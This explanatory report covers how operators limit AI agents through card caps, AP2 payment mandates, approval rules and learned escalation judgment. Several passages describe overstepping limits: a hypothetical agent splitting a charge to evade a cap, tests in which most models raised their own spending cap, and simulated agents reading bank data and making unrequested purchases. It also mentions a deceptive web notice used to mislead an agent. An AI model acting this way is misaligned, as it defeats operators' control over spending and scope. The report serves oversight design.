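# Spending and scope limits set by operators, and learned judgment of stakes, in AI agents

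## Two places where a limit can sit

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as paying an invoice, booking a room, sending an email or deleting a file. People who give work to an agent can restrict what it does in two ways. They can set limits outside the model, such as a cap on purchases or a rule that certain actions require a person's approval. Or they can rely on the model to judge, from its training, when an action is serious enough to pause.

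An operator's spending cap and an agent's learned judgment of stakes can lead to very different decisions about the same purchase. For example, a company might tell its office agent to book a hotel for a conference and give it a card with a cap of $500 per transaction. The card issuer would approve a $280 room that is non-refundable and on the wrong dates, but decline a $520 room that is refundable and on the right dates.

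The cap worked as designed both times, and both results are bad for the company. It loses $280 on the first room, and its employee still has nowhere to sleep. Booking the second room would have risked very little, since the company could have cancelled and recovered the money. The price of a purchase is only a rough guide to its stakes, meaning what the company loses if the purchase is wrong. Here the dates and refund terms matter more than the price, and the cap checks neither. A model that reads the booking page can check both, but its training determines whether it does and whether it stops when something looks wrong.

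### From request to action

The model requests a booking, and software outside the model makes it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application around it. The developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs they take. The model decides when to call one and emits a structured request. Either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers then run the operation and return the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence, in which the application runs code between the model's call and its final answer.

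In the hotel case, the request would be a few lines of data giving the name of the booking function, the hotel, the arrival and departure dates, and the rate. No money has moved when the model emits those lines. Software can still inspect the request and refuse it, and the card issuer can decline the charge. A limit can therefore sit between the request and its effect, or inside the model, where training shapes whether the model makes the request at all.

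*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides a working agent into the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory and credentials, along with any approval gates or cost limits. The environment is whatever the action changes, in this case the hotel's reservation system and the company's bank account. Zhu and Cai argue that performance should often be attributed to the whole configuration, because changing the harness can change the same model's results. Restraint should be treated the same way, since an agent that has never overspent may have a careful model or a card with a strict limit, and an investigator can't tell which from its spending record alone.

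### Principals, operators and scope

The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. The operator is whoever deploys and configures the agent. The company in the hotel case is both if its own IT department set up the agent and chose the $500 cap. If the company rents the agent from a travel firm that chose the cap, the travel firm is the operator, and a party that had no say in the limit may have to pay for a bad booking.

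Sources use "operator" and "principal" differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, counts operators, users and Anthropic itself as principals. Zhu and Cai use "operator" for a person who approves or monitors actions on the principal's behalf.

A delegation also has a scope, the set of actions, objects and recipients it covers. The company's request for a conference hotel room covers searching for, comparing and booking a room on the conference dates, but not renting a car. An action outside the scope is overreach, whether or not it does harm. Suppose that after the decline the agent gets the hotel to split the $520 into two charges of $260. Both charges pass the cap, the employee has the right room and nobody loses money. The agent has still overreached, because it worked around a limit on the authority the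 company gave it.

### Enforced limits, stated limits and learned thresholds

An enforced limit, such as the card cap, is checked outside the model by software or a payment network that can refuse the action. Operators can also enforce approval rules, which allow a kind of action, block it, or send it to a person to decide. Under schemes such as the Agent Payments Protocol, merchants and payment firms can also verify a purchase using a payment mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. A lecture on agent permissions at UT Austin points out that enforced limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

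A stated limit is one the model receives in words. The company could write "spend no more than $500 per transaction" into the agent's instructions, with or without a cap on the card. If it relies on the instruction alone, a $520 booking goes through whenever the model overlooks the instruction, misreads it, or treats $520 as close enough. Anthropic distinguishes stated limits from enforced ones in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

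*Enforced* and *stated* limits can also have different effects. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents that repaired single functions under a resource budget, and compared budgets the model was told about with budgets it was not. Enforcing the budget lowered the share of successful repairs by 20 percentage points. Telling the model about it made no detectable difference, though the experiment was designed to detect effects of about 10 points and could have missed a smaller one. The models were compressed open-weight ones, and the paper cautions that the result may not hold for frontier models, which follow instructions differently. The result is a reason not to assume that stating a limit in the instructions has the same effect as enforcing it, but it is weak evidence about how a current agent would respond to a stated spending limit.

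A learned threshold is the point at which training has led a model to escalate, which means handing the decision to a person instead of acting alone. Nobody sets it as a number. Ideally, it would depend on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how disruptive it would be to interrupt the person.

Developers publish the behavior they are aiming for. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to identify actions that are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarizes the guidance on side effects: minimize irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises, favor approaches that can be undone, and balance all of this against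 completing the task quickly and well. That guidance favors the refundable room and gives the hotel agent a reason to check the dates before paying for a non-refundable one. It sets no dollar limit, and two models trained to follow it could stop at different points.

### What each approach offers and how it fails

An enforced limit lets the operator say in advance what will happen and show afterwards that it did. Switching models or tricking the model won't get a single $501 charge through a working $500 cap. Anthropic says in its constitution that clear rules have similar advantages. They are transparent in advance, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make manipulation harder. Anthropic still generally prefers to cultivate judgment, reasoning that rules often don't cover a situation that comes up and work badly when a model follows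 them rigidly. It thinks firm rules make the most sense where errors are very serious, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

That comparison, however, is between two ways of guiding a model's behavior. A model can break a rule it has learned to follow, so such a rule is not an enforced limit.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a customer-service test that shows the difference. An operator asked for an immediate refund of $1,200 from an agent whose support role had a limit of $500 per call. The agent succeeded if it issued no refund and escalated the request. Under SKILDER, the setup with an enforced ceiling, the ceiling held in all 60 runs, but the agent handled the request correctly in only 48. Two multi-agent setups handled it correctly in 57 and 54 of 60 runs, but they had no enforced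 ceiling, so the software would not have blocked a $1,200 refund if a model had submitted one.

An operator who cares most about the worst case would choose the ceiling and accept the 12 mishandled requests. But this was one scenario, and the request was far over the limit, the kind a ceiling is meant to stop. The ceiling would not have stopped a mistaken refund of $280.

Enforced limits miss such cases because they check only what they were built to check. Zhu and Cai note that a technically successful call can violate a preference the user never stated, and that a series of calls that each follow the rules can together produce a result that breaks them. Two wrong rooms at $280 each cost $560 in total, but each booking passes a per-transaction cap.

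The software can also be faulty. *Concordat* (2026) presents a framework that gives agents budgets in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls and dollars, and stops a run when any budget runs out. In version 0.0.3, the code that ran the agents did not stop them when the dollar budget ran out; the next version fixed this. The code still has no record of what each model costs, so the application has to report the dollar amounts. If it reports them wrongly, the framework will enforce the wrong limit.

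Learned judgment fits the case better than a fixed limit because a capable model can consider the dates, the refund terms and anything else on the booking page, including things nobody thought to write a rule about. But there is no guarantee that the model will judge as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, in part because training cannot cover every situation and in part because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. Anthropic points out in its constitution that a model's errors can also repeat across many conversations. A badly placed learned threshold is present wherever the model is used, while a badly chosen cap affects only the company that set it.

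A model that reads the page can also be misled by it. A false notice on the hotel's website saying that the conference has moved by a week could lead an otherwise careful agent to book the wrong dates, though it would not change the card cap. OpenAI includes this kind of deception by a third party among the risks of agents that act.

A learned threshold for requesting confirmation can be too low as well as too high. Zhu and Cai observe that requiring confirmation for every action can eliminate the value of delegation. If an agent asks an employee about each room, the employee might as well make the booking.

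Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work for people to interpret when they act and for courts to apply afterwards. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) described the difference as one of timing: a rule's details are settled before people act, and a standard's are settled afterwards. The $500 cap is a rule, and it is easy to write only because it leaves out things like dates and refund terms. To cover those, the company would have to think through bookings it has not yet made. "Book sensibly and ask if in doubt" takes almost no work to write, but the model then has to work out what is sensible for every booking, as does whoever reviews the booking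 later.

The hotel case leaves three questions open. The first is what each kind of limit stops in practice and what it misses. The second is what an agent should do when nobody has stated a limit, as when the company hands over a card with no cap and says only to find something near the venue. The third is whether explicit limits weaken the model's own judgment. An agent that can rely on the card to stop bad purchases might check the dates less carefully on anything under $500. The refund test doesn't settle this third question. The agent with the enforced ceiling handled the request correctly less often, but the setups also differed in how they organized the agents and their tools, so the ceiling may not have contributed to the gap.

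## How payment mandates and card limits stop a purchase

The card issuer in the hotel case checked the price of each room against a $500 limit. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, the seller and the payment firms can check more than the price, because they compare the purchase with signed mandates before they complete it.

The current version has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers paying for it. Each has an open form, which sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorizes one finished order. Older descriptions use other names. Mehrotra's *Agent Payments Protocol* (2025), written for PayPal, lists an intent mandate for conditions the user approves in advance, a cart mandate for a specific cart, and a payment mandate.

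*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates the current version of AP2, 0.2, to April 2026. The researchers found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own test system. The account below therefore describes the checks the specification requires, not how they have worked in real shops.

### Who takes part

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. In the hotel case, the company's agent is the shopping agent and the hotel is the merchant. A credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a token that stands in for the company's card. A merchant payment processor handles the payment for the hotel. The trusted surface is the screen where the employee reads what she is about to authorize and consents. One firm can fill several of these roles.

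The trusted surface must not run on a language model. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use one, but they must check mandates with deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. If the hotel takes bookings through a chatbot, the agent can't persuade the chatbot to skip the check, because separate code performs it. The conditions in a mandate are therefore enforced, unlike a spending rule in the agent's instructions.

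### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the employee stays at her screen while the agent books. The agent and the hotel's system put together a booking, and the hotel signs it. AP2 calls the signed booking the checkout. The agent then asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.

Next, the agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the same hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone later changes the room or the price, the new hash won't match the one in the mandates.

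AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the remaining steps. The trusted surface displays the drafts, and the employee confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and consents. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with a key that belongs to either the employee or the firm providing the agent, depending on the setup. If the key is the firm's, the hotel relies on the firm to have obtained her consent properly.

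The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the checkout mandate with the current booking and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the hotel each return a signed receipt.

If the hotel's rate rises from $280 to $310 after the employee consents, the comparison fails and the purchase stops. But every signature and hash is still correct if the $280 room was for the wrong dates from the start, so only the employee can catch that mistake, by reading the dates before she consents. This gives the company a human check on each booking but takes some of her time.

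### A purchase after the user has left

Some tasks can't wait for the user. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The user has no finished order to approve yet, so they sign open mandates with conditions for the agent to meet.

The agent drafts these conditions. It must first repeat back to the user what it thinks she wants it to buy, and she approves the conditions on the trusted surface. The open mandates include the agent's public key, the published half of a key pair, which others use to verify the agent's signature, so an agent without the matching private key can't use them. AP2 recommends that the mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

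When tickets go on sale, the agent assembles an order and the seller signs the checkout. The agent then writes closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the user's open mandates. The seller checks the order against the conditions the user approved for the tickets, and the credential provider checks it against those she approved for the payment. To protect her privacy, the agent shows each of them only the conditions it needs.

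A seller or credential provider that finds a broken condition must refuse and return an error. Either can also report an unresolved condition and bring the user back to approve the finished order herself. A seller can require this approval when it isn't sure it can meet the request, for example because the user named no specific product.

The user's approval of the draft matters more here than when she is present. If the agent misunderstood the request, the mistake goes into the conditions, and later checks will compare the order with those mistaken conditions. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv and colleagues make it a security requirement that verifiers enforce the conditions in an open mandate, but they don't assume that those conditions faithfully represent what the user wanted.

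### What a mandate can restrict

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions on payments and describes how software evaluates each one. The conditions on the goods are in the checkout mandate. The table applies the main payment conditions to the hotel booking.

| Condition | A purchase passes if | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment is in the right currency and within the minimum and maximum | A $500 maximum stops the $520 room but not the $280 one |
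| Allowed payees | The payee is on the approved list | The agent can't pay a hotel that isn't on the list |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate comes to no more than the total | A $500 budget stops a second $280 room |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the limit | The agent could make one booking a month, up to 12 |
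| Execution date | The payment date falls within a set period | The company controls when it pays, not which nights it pays for |
| Line items | The items and quantities match the approved choices | The agent can't book a room type that isn't among them |

A payment mandate can also restrict the payment method and tie the payment to a particular checkout mandate. A checkout mandate can list the merchants the agent may buy from.

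AP2 includes a sample shoe purchase. The open mandates allow the agent to spend up to $200 at one merchant on one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, so the purchase passes. At $201, it would exceed the limit and fail. If the agent had picked size 10 for $199, the purchase would still meet the payment conditions, but the merchant would have to refuse it because the product's ID isn't on the approved list. A mandate can therefore block some wrong items that a spending cap would allow, provided that the approved list contains the right items.

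The hotel booking is harder to describe in these terms because none of the standard conditions covers the dates of a stay or whether the guest can get a refund. In the sneaker sample, the signed checkout records a 30-day return policy, but no standard condition tests it. If a hotel gave each combination of room and dates its own product ID, the line-item check could catch the wrong dates. Developers can also define new conditions under AP2 if they specify the fields and the method of evaluation, but a condition that a room must be refundable would only help with hotels whose software can evaluate it.

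AP2 defines the amount range in cents, and its full sample writes the $200 limit as 20000. But a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confuses the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low, and the software would enforce it.

A program can check a maximum price from a single request, but to check the budget and recurrence conditions it needs a record of every earlier payment under the mandate. The party doing the checking has to keep that record and add each payment to it after approval.

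### Limits on an agent's card

Operators can restrict an agent by giving it its own card, which doesn't require merchants to support a new protocol. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes how the payment company lets businesses do this. The operator can limit both the amount of each authorization, which is the approval a merchant requests before charging the card, and the total over a period. In one of Stripe's examples, the limits are $100 per authorization and $1,000 per month.

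The operator can also restrict the card to certain types of business. Stripe suggests letting a travel-booking agent pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants or shops. For a single errand, the operator can issue a card that stops working after one use. That would prevent the agent from booking a second room on the same card, even if both rooms together cost less than the limit.

These settings are the same for every purchase until the operator changes them. Stripe also lets the operator run its own check on each purchase. When a merchant requests authorization, Stripe sends the operator's software the amount and the merchant's name, business category and location. It also sends any notes the operator attached to the card, such as the order number and the supplier the agent is supposed to use. The software can then decline a payment to the wrong supplier or for more than the order should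 cost.

By default, the software has two seconds to answer. If it doesn't, Stripe applies the card's standard rules. An operator that relies on its own check for an important restriction should therefore make those rules strict enough to be safe when the check fails. Two seconds is also too short for a person to review most purchases, so an operator that wants human approval needs to arrange it before the agent tries to pay.

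Stripe's sample request doesn't list what the agent is buying. For the hotel booking, it would show a $280 payment to a hotel, as the operator expects, but not the wrong dates. AP2's checkout mandate has an advantage here because the merchant, which knows what it is selling, takes part in the check.

A card limit also applies to the authorization, and the final charge can be different. Stripe gives the example of a merchant that gets authorization for $75 and later charges $92. A restaurant might add a tip, or a supplier might charge in full for a partial delivery. A hotel could get approval for a $495 room and then charge more than $500. The agent would have stayed within its limit, but the company would have to notice the difference and dispute it.

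### Tokens tied to a seller, an agent or an order

An operator can also give the agent a token instead of the card number. The firm that issues this substitute credential can restrict where and how it works. According to Stripe, an agent can pay with a Shared Payment Token, which the operator creates from the agent's card for a particular seller. Visa and Mastercard can create their own tokens for agents from the same card.

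In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (January 2026) said that tokens in the company's Agent Pay program tie an agent to an individual user. They said this protects the user's payment details and lets purchases go ahead without the user's constant involvement. They also said the industry still needed protocols and rules, including ways to keep people in control of what an agent can buy.

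The programs differ in what their tokens do. A token tied to a user and an agent helps a payment firm recognize who is behind a purchase. A token for one seller also prevents the agent from spending the money elsewhere. AP2 sets an even narrower limit because it requires the payment processor to check that the token belongs to a particular order.

Payments through Agent Pay also run through the normal card system. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments, that this system authorizes each payment separately. They think this makes it a poor fit for tasks with many small payments. Approving each payment also doesn't by itself limit total spending, so someone has to keep a running total, as Stripe does for a monthly card limit.

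Working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, are still standardizing the Agent Payments Protocol. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that card networks have begun to promote agent payments, using flight and hotel bookings as examples.

### Why a budget has to be reserved

A running total is harder to enforce when several payments are under way at once. Suppose the company allows $500 for a trip and uses one agent for the flight and another for the hotel. The flight costs $300 and the room $280. If both agents check the budget before either has paid, each finds $500 available. Both payments pass, and the company spends $580.

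The solution is to reserve the money before the work starts. In the system that Nandi and colleagues built, a trusted coordinator must claim an allowance for each task in a single step that no other claim can interrupt. Once the coordinator has claimed $300 for the flight agent, it can claim at most $200 for the hotel agent. The hotel agent then learns that the $280 room is too expensive before it tries to book, while it can still look for another room or ask for more money.

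The $300 has to stay reserved even if the company stops the flight agent, because the agent may already have sent a payment that hasn't gone through. If the company released the $300, the hotel agent could claim the full $500, and the company would spend $800 if the flight payment then completed. When the company retires the allowance, TrustBound therefore releases the $300 only if it hasn't been claimed.

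Nandi and colleagues describe a similar problem with a single payment. A hotel agent requests $200, and the payment service forwards the request but gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, which prevents new requests, but the $200 payment may have already completed or could still complete minutes later. The business needs to know whether any more money can leave and, separately, which payments went through.

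The payment service records each payment before authorizing it, so its list of payments is always complete. When the business wants to close its accounts, the service stops accepting new payments and then finds out what happened to every payment on the list. It also refuses to send the same payment twice. In 40 tests with simple programs in place of agents, some programs kept retrying after a lost reply, but none caused a second charge.

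There is less evidence for the reservation rule. Nandi and colleagues proved that their method accounts for every payment under certain assumptions, including that all payments go through the service. Their proof doesn't cover sums of money or the rules for spending allowances, which they only tested. Their main experiments used simulated payments. Their system doesn't automatically free claimed money, so an overly cautious reservation could leave the company unable to use part of its budget.

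Dakota, a payment platform, counts a scheduled payment against an agent's budget for the period in which it falls due, even before sending it. An agent that has scheduled a $300 payment for next month therefore has $300 less to spend that month. Dakota also distinguishes limits for each payee from limits on the total, and it requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before anyone adds a payee. Without that ceiling, an agent with a separate $500 budget for each hotel could spend $1,000 once a second hotel was added to its list.

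Software that enforces AP2's budget condition must add each payment to the total after approving it. Two requests that arrive together could both pass if the software compares them with the old total. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Because this rule is addressed to the agent, the party checking the payments has to track pending requests itself to enforce it.

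### What the checks cannot see

A purchase can pass all these checks and still be a mistake, most simply when the agent buys the wrong item within the limit. Reiskind and colleagues imagine a customer who asks an agent for the best pair of blue pants in their size for under $50. The agent might buy teal trousers, or it might use the British meaning of "pants" and buy blue underwear. Both cost less than $50. A list of approved products would rule out the underwear, but the customer would have to do much of the shopping to write it.

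The limit may also allow purchases the user didn't want. A user who sets a limit of $1,000 for two concert tickets may expect to pay about $600 and choose the higher figure so that the agent doesn't miss out. If the agent then pays $990 for poor seats, the price is within the limit she signed. Her request for seats close to the stage would stop the purchase only if someone had turned it into a condition, such as a list of acceptable seats. A lower limit would reduce this risk, but the agent would then miss more tickets that she would have been happy with.

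A budget stops a series of payments that adds up to too much, but it doesn't stop a monthly subscription that stays within budget for a year after the only employee who used it has left. Each payment goes to an approved payee, on schedule, for the expected amount. An operator could make the authorization expire sooner so that someone has to renew it, but that only helps if the person checks whether anyone still needs the subscription.

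The type of limit can matter as much as its size. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each payment but wants no more than one recipient to change. If the payer enforces this by capping the total that can go to alternative recipients, the cap has to be at least 12 to let the largest payment's recipient change. But a cap of 12 also lets the recipients of all three smaller payments change. Limiting the number of changes to one prevents this, though it doesn't establish that the one change was correct.

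In each of these cases, the missing information is about what the principal wanted. Operators can add some of it to the limits, such as a list of products or a maximum number of changes. The rest depends on the agent's judgment or on a person who reviews the purchase before it goes through.

### Disputes over a purchase within the limit

Suppose the agent books the $280 room on the wrong dates, and the company wants its money back. If the booking went through AP2, it left a signed record of the order, the conditions, the payment and each party's response. AP2 describes these documents as evidence of what the user and the other parties each saw. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how long anyone must keep the evidence.

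The record shows whether the hotel changed the order after the agent accepted it, whether the payment exceeded the amount the employee approved, and whether the hotel accepted an order that broke one of her conditions. It also preserves any terms the hotel included in the signed checkout. If those terms allowed cancellation, the company could use them to get a refund without proving that anyone made a mistake.

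Whether the employee was present also affects what the hotel can prove from the record. If she approved the finished booking herself, the hotel can show that she consented to those dates. If she had left, it can show only that she approved a set of conditions and that the agent chose a booking within them. It can't show which dates she had in mind unless the conditions included them. The company might then blame the agent's provider for misunderstanding her, but the mandate doesn't determine whether the provider has to pay.

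Mehrotra expects mandates to strengthen merchants' evidence in disputes and to protect consumers from unauthorized activity by agents. Those benefits are clearest when the agent exceeded its authority. When it stayed within the limit, the same evidence may make it harder for the customer to recover the money, because it shows the purchase was authorized. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, similarly describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business.

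The existing card process has a comparable gap. Stripe shows how an operator can dispute an extra $17 as unauthorized when the authorized amount was $75 and the final charge was $92. The operator has to submit the dispute within 110 days of the transaction clearing. But the hotel charged exactly the $280 that the agent accepted, so the company couldn't use that argument and would have to rely on the hotel's refund policy or some other claim.

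Who should pay for such mistakes remains unsettled. Reiskind and colleagues ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer who delegated the purchase should bear the cost of returning the wrong item, but don't choose. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks set liability rules. Until those rules exist, an operator shouldn't treat a signed mandate as insurance against a bad purchase, and should set the limit at an amount it can afford to lose on a single purchase.

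### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

A spending cap is enforced only if the agent cannot change it. In wallet tests reported in *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026), nine of ten models raised their own cap in at least one run.

Whether the agent can change a cap depends on what the operator gives it access to. Under AP2, the agent can sign a closed mandate with its own key, but it can't use that key to widen the conditions the user signed. With a Stripe card, the operator can change the limits at any time using a secret key for its account. Stripe also lets businesses ask an agent to create new cards if their account has the necessary access. An agent with that access and the secret key could raise its own limit or issue itself another card.

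The company in the hotel case should therefore keep the key that controls the card limits in a system the agent can't use. The company should also decide in advance who can approve a higher limit, since an agent that finds a suitable room for $520 will have a good reason to request an increase.

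## How approval rules send decisions back to people

If an agent with a $500 limit finds the right room for $520, someone needs to decide whether it can exceed the limit. An approval rule can send that decision to a person. Most systems use three kinds of rule: an allow rule lets an action run, an ask rule holds it until a person answers, and a never rule (or deny rule) blocks it.

### The parts of a rule

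*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each request before passing it on. The program takes its rules from a signed mandate, as AP2 does, but the mandate can cover any tool, not only payments.

A mandate in this system is a list of grants. Each grant names a tool and can restrict the tool's inputs, for example to an exact value, a list of values or a range of numbers. It also has an oversight class, which is auto, confirm or forbid, and it can have a quota, such as a maximum total for payments. The company in the hotel case could write these grants:

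| Tool | Restrictions on the request | Oversight class | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a room | Conference dates, price up to $500 | Auto | One booking |
| Book a room | Conference dates, price above $500 and up to $800 | Confirm | One booking |
| Rent a car | None | Forbid | None |

Mandato would hold the $520 room until an employee confirmed it. It would refuse the $280 room on the wrong dates, because it denies any request that no grant covers. Unlike a card charge, the booking request includes the dates as separate inputs, so a rule on the request can check them. The rule could also check the refund terms, but only if the booking tool takes them as an input.

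The company has to write the confirm grant if it wants a person to decide. With only the first grant, Mandato would block the $520 room instead of sending it to an employee. Racioppi is still building the system and reports no test results.

Systems differ in how they resolve conflicts between overlapping rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Mandato's published formula permits a request if any matching grant is auto, even if another matching grant requires confirmation. An operator who added a confirm grant to a broad auto grant would therefore get no extra prompts.

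### Matching an action to a rule

The simplest rule applies to every use of a named tool. This works well for a tool with one purpose, such as cancelling a booking, but poorly for a command line, because an agent can do almost anything through it.

A rule on a tool's inputs is narrower, but it can miss the same action in another form. An operator can have Claude Code refuse commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. But the rule doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns operators not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

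A rule can also refer to a consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, whichever tool the agent uses. This helps people who don't know what the tools do, but software then has to work out each tool's consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a prototype in which a language model reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs and assigns the tool to categories. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the model's instructions, the model's main label matched the human annotators' 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched theirs 69% of the time.

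Yan then simulated "never" rules for each type of action. The prototype let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. It labels each tool rather than each request, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a risky one. Yan concludes that the prototype isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### An approval threshold in dollars

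Amounts are easier to match because payment requests include them as numbers. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the company ChainIT, gives the invented example of a firm called Acme. Acme lets its purchasing agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. The agent can prepare larger payments, or payments to new vendors, but people have to approve them.

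A $3,800 invoice from an established vendor is within the limits, so the agent pays it without involving anyone. The agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor. Jane, the finance director, can approve payments up to $100,000, but Acme also requires a second approver for payments above $25,000. Both must approve the exact payment, including the payee and the destination account. If any of those details changes, they must approve it again.

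Their approval covers only that purchase. The agent's next payment faces the same $5,000 and $25,000 limits, and the new vendor isn't added to the approved list. Many of Claude Code's prompts let users either approve a command once or approve it and stop future prompts for similar commands. The broader approval can save a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project.

Like the hotel card's cap, these limits let some mistakes through, such as a $3,800 bill from an approved vendor for a service Acme had already cancelled. But a seventh $3,800 invoice in one month would exceed the monthly limit, even if it was routine. If Acme lowered the $5,000 threshold, Jane would see more of the mistaken invoices, but she would also have to read more of the correct ones.

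### A test of rules that users wrote themselves

Yan also tested whether people could use approval rules to keep an agent within its task. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were needed for the tasks the user had assigned. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

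One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

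| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on setup and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and model review was 14.5 points but wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed a high share of the necessary actions. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the setup.

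Participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for private information, even though no assigned task required any and a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. They didn't know what the assistant would try, so they had a reason to decide case by case. But when prompted, 15 of the 23 let it read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

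A dollar threshold wouldn't have solved the problem either. The two purchases nobody had requested cost $12 and $25, and the ride the user needed cost $35. If the agent had needed approval only for purchases of $30 or more, it could have made both unrequested purchases without asking but would have had to ask about the ride.

Approving overreach is sometimes reasonable. A traveler who sees a $12 insurance offer may decide that she wants it, even though she didn't ask for it. But some approvals contradicted answers that participants had given a few minutes earlier about what an assistant should do. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had said the assistant should never take. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

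### How far the result goes

Yan's participants followed a scripted simulation and couldn't lose any money or data, so they may have approved actions they would have refused with their own accounts. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing rules.

The approval rates of 66.8% and 40.3% aren't directly comparable. Participants who had to approve or deny every action saw all seven overreach prompts, while those with rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Someone who had chosen "never" for private information was never asked whether to allow a request to read her messages, so she couldn't deny it, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. This can't explain the whole difference, because counting all 31 overreach actions that "never" rules blocked as denials would lower the rate only from 66.8% to about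 58%. The 20.1-point gap in blocking doesn't have this problem, because it includes all seven actions for every participant.

Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, and these later recruits could have differed from the rest. They don't explain the gap, which was 25.0 points among the 94 participants from the first stage. But only 16 of those participants had written rules, and the interval was wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

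Yan is also the study's sole author, and the approval rates depend on which actions count as overreach. One of the seven was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. All 31 participants whose rules prompted them about the call approved it. Without the airport call, the approval rate would still be higher for participants with rules, at about 61%, than for those asked to approve every action, at 32%.

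### How people answer prompts at work

Software developers approve an even larger share of the prompts they see. The often-repeated figure of 93% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't give a sample size or time period. A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%.

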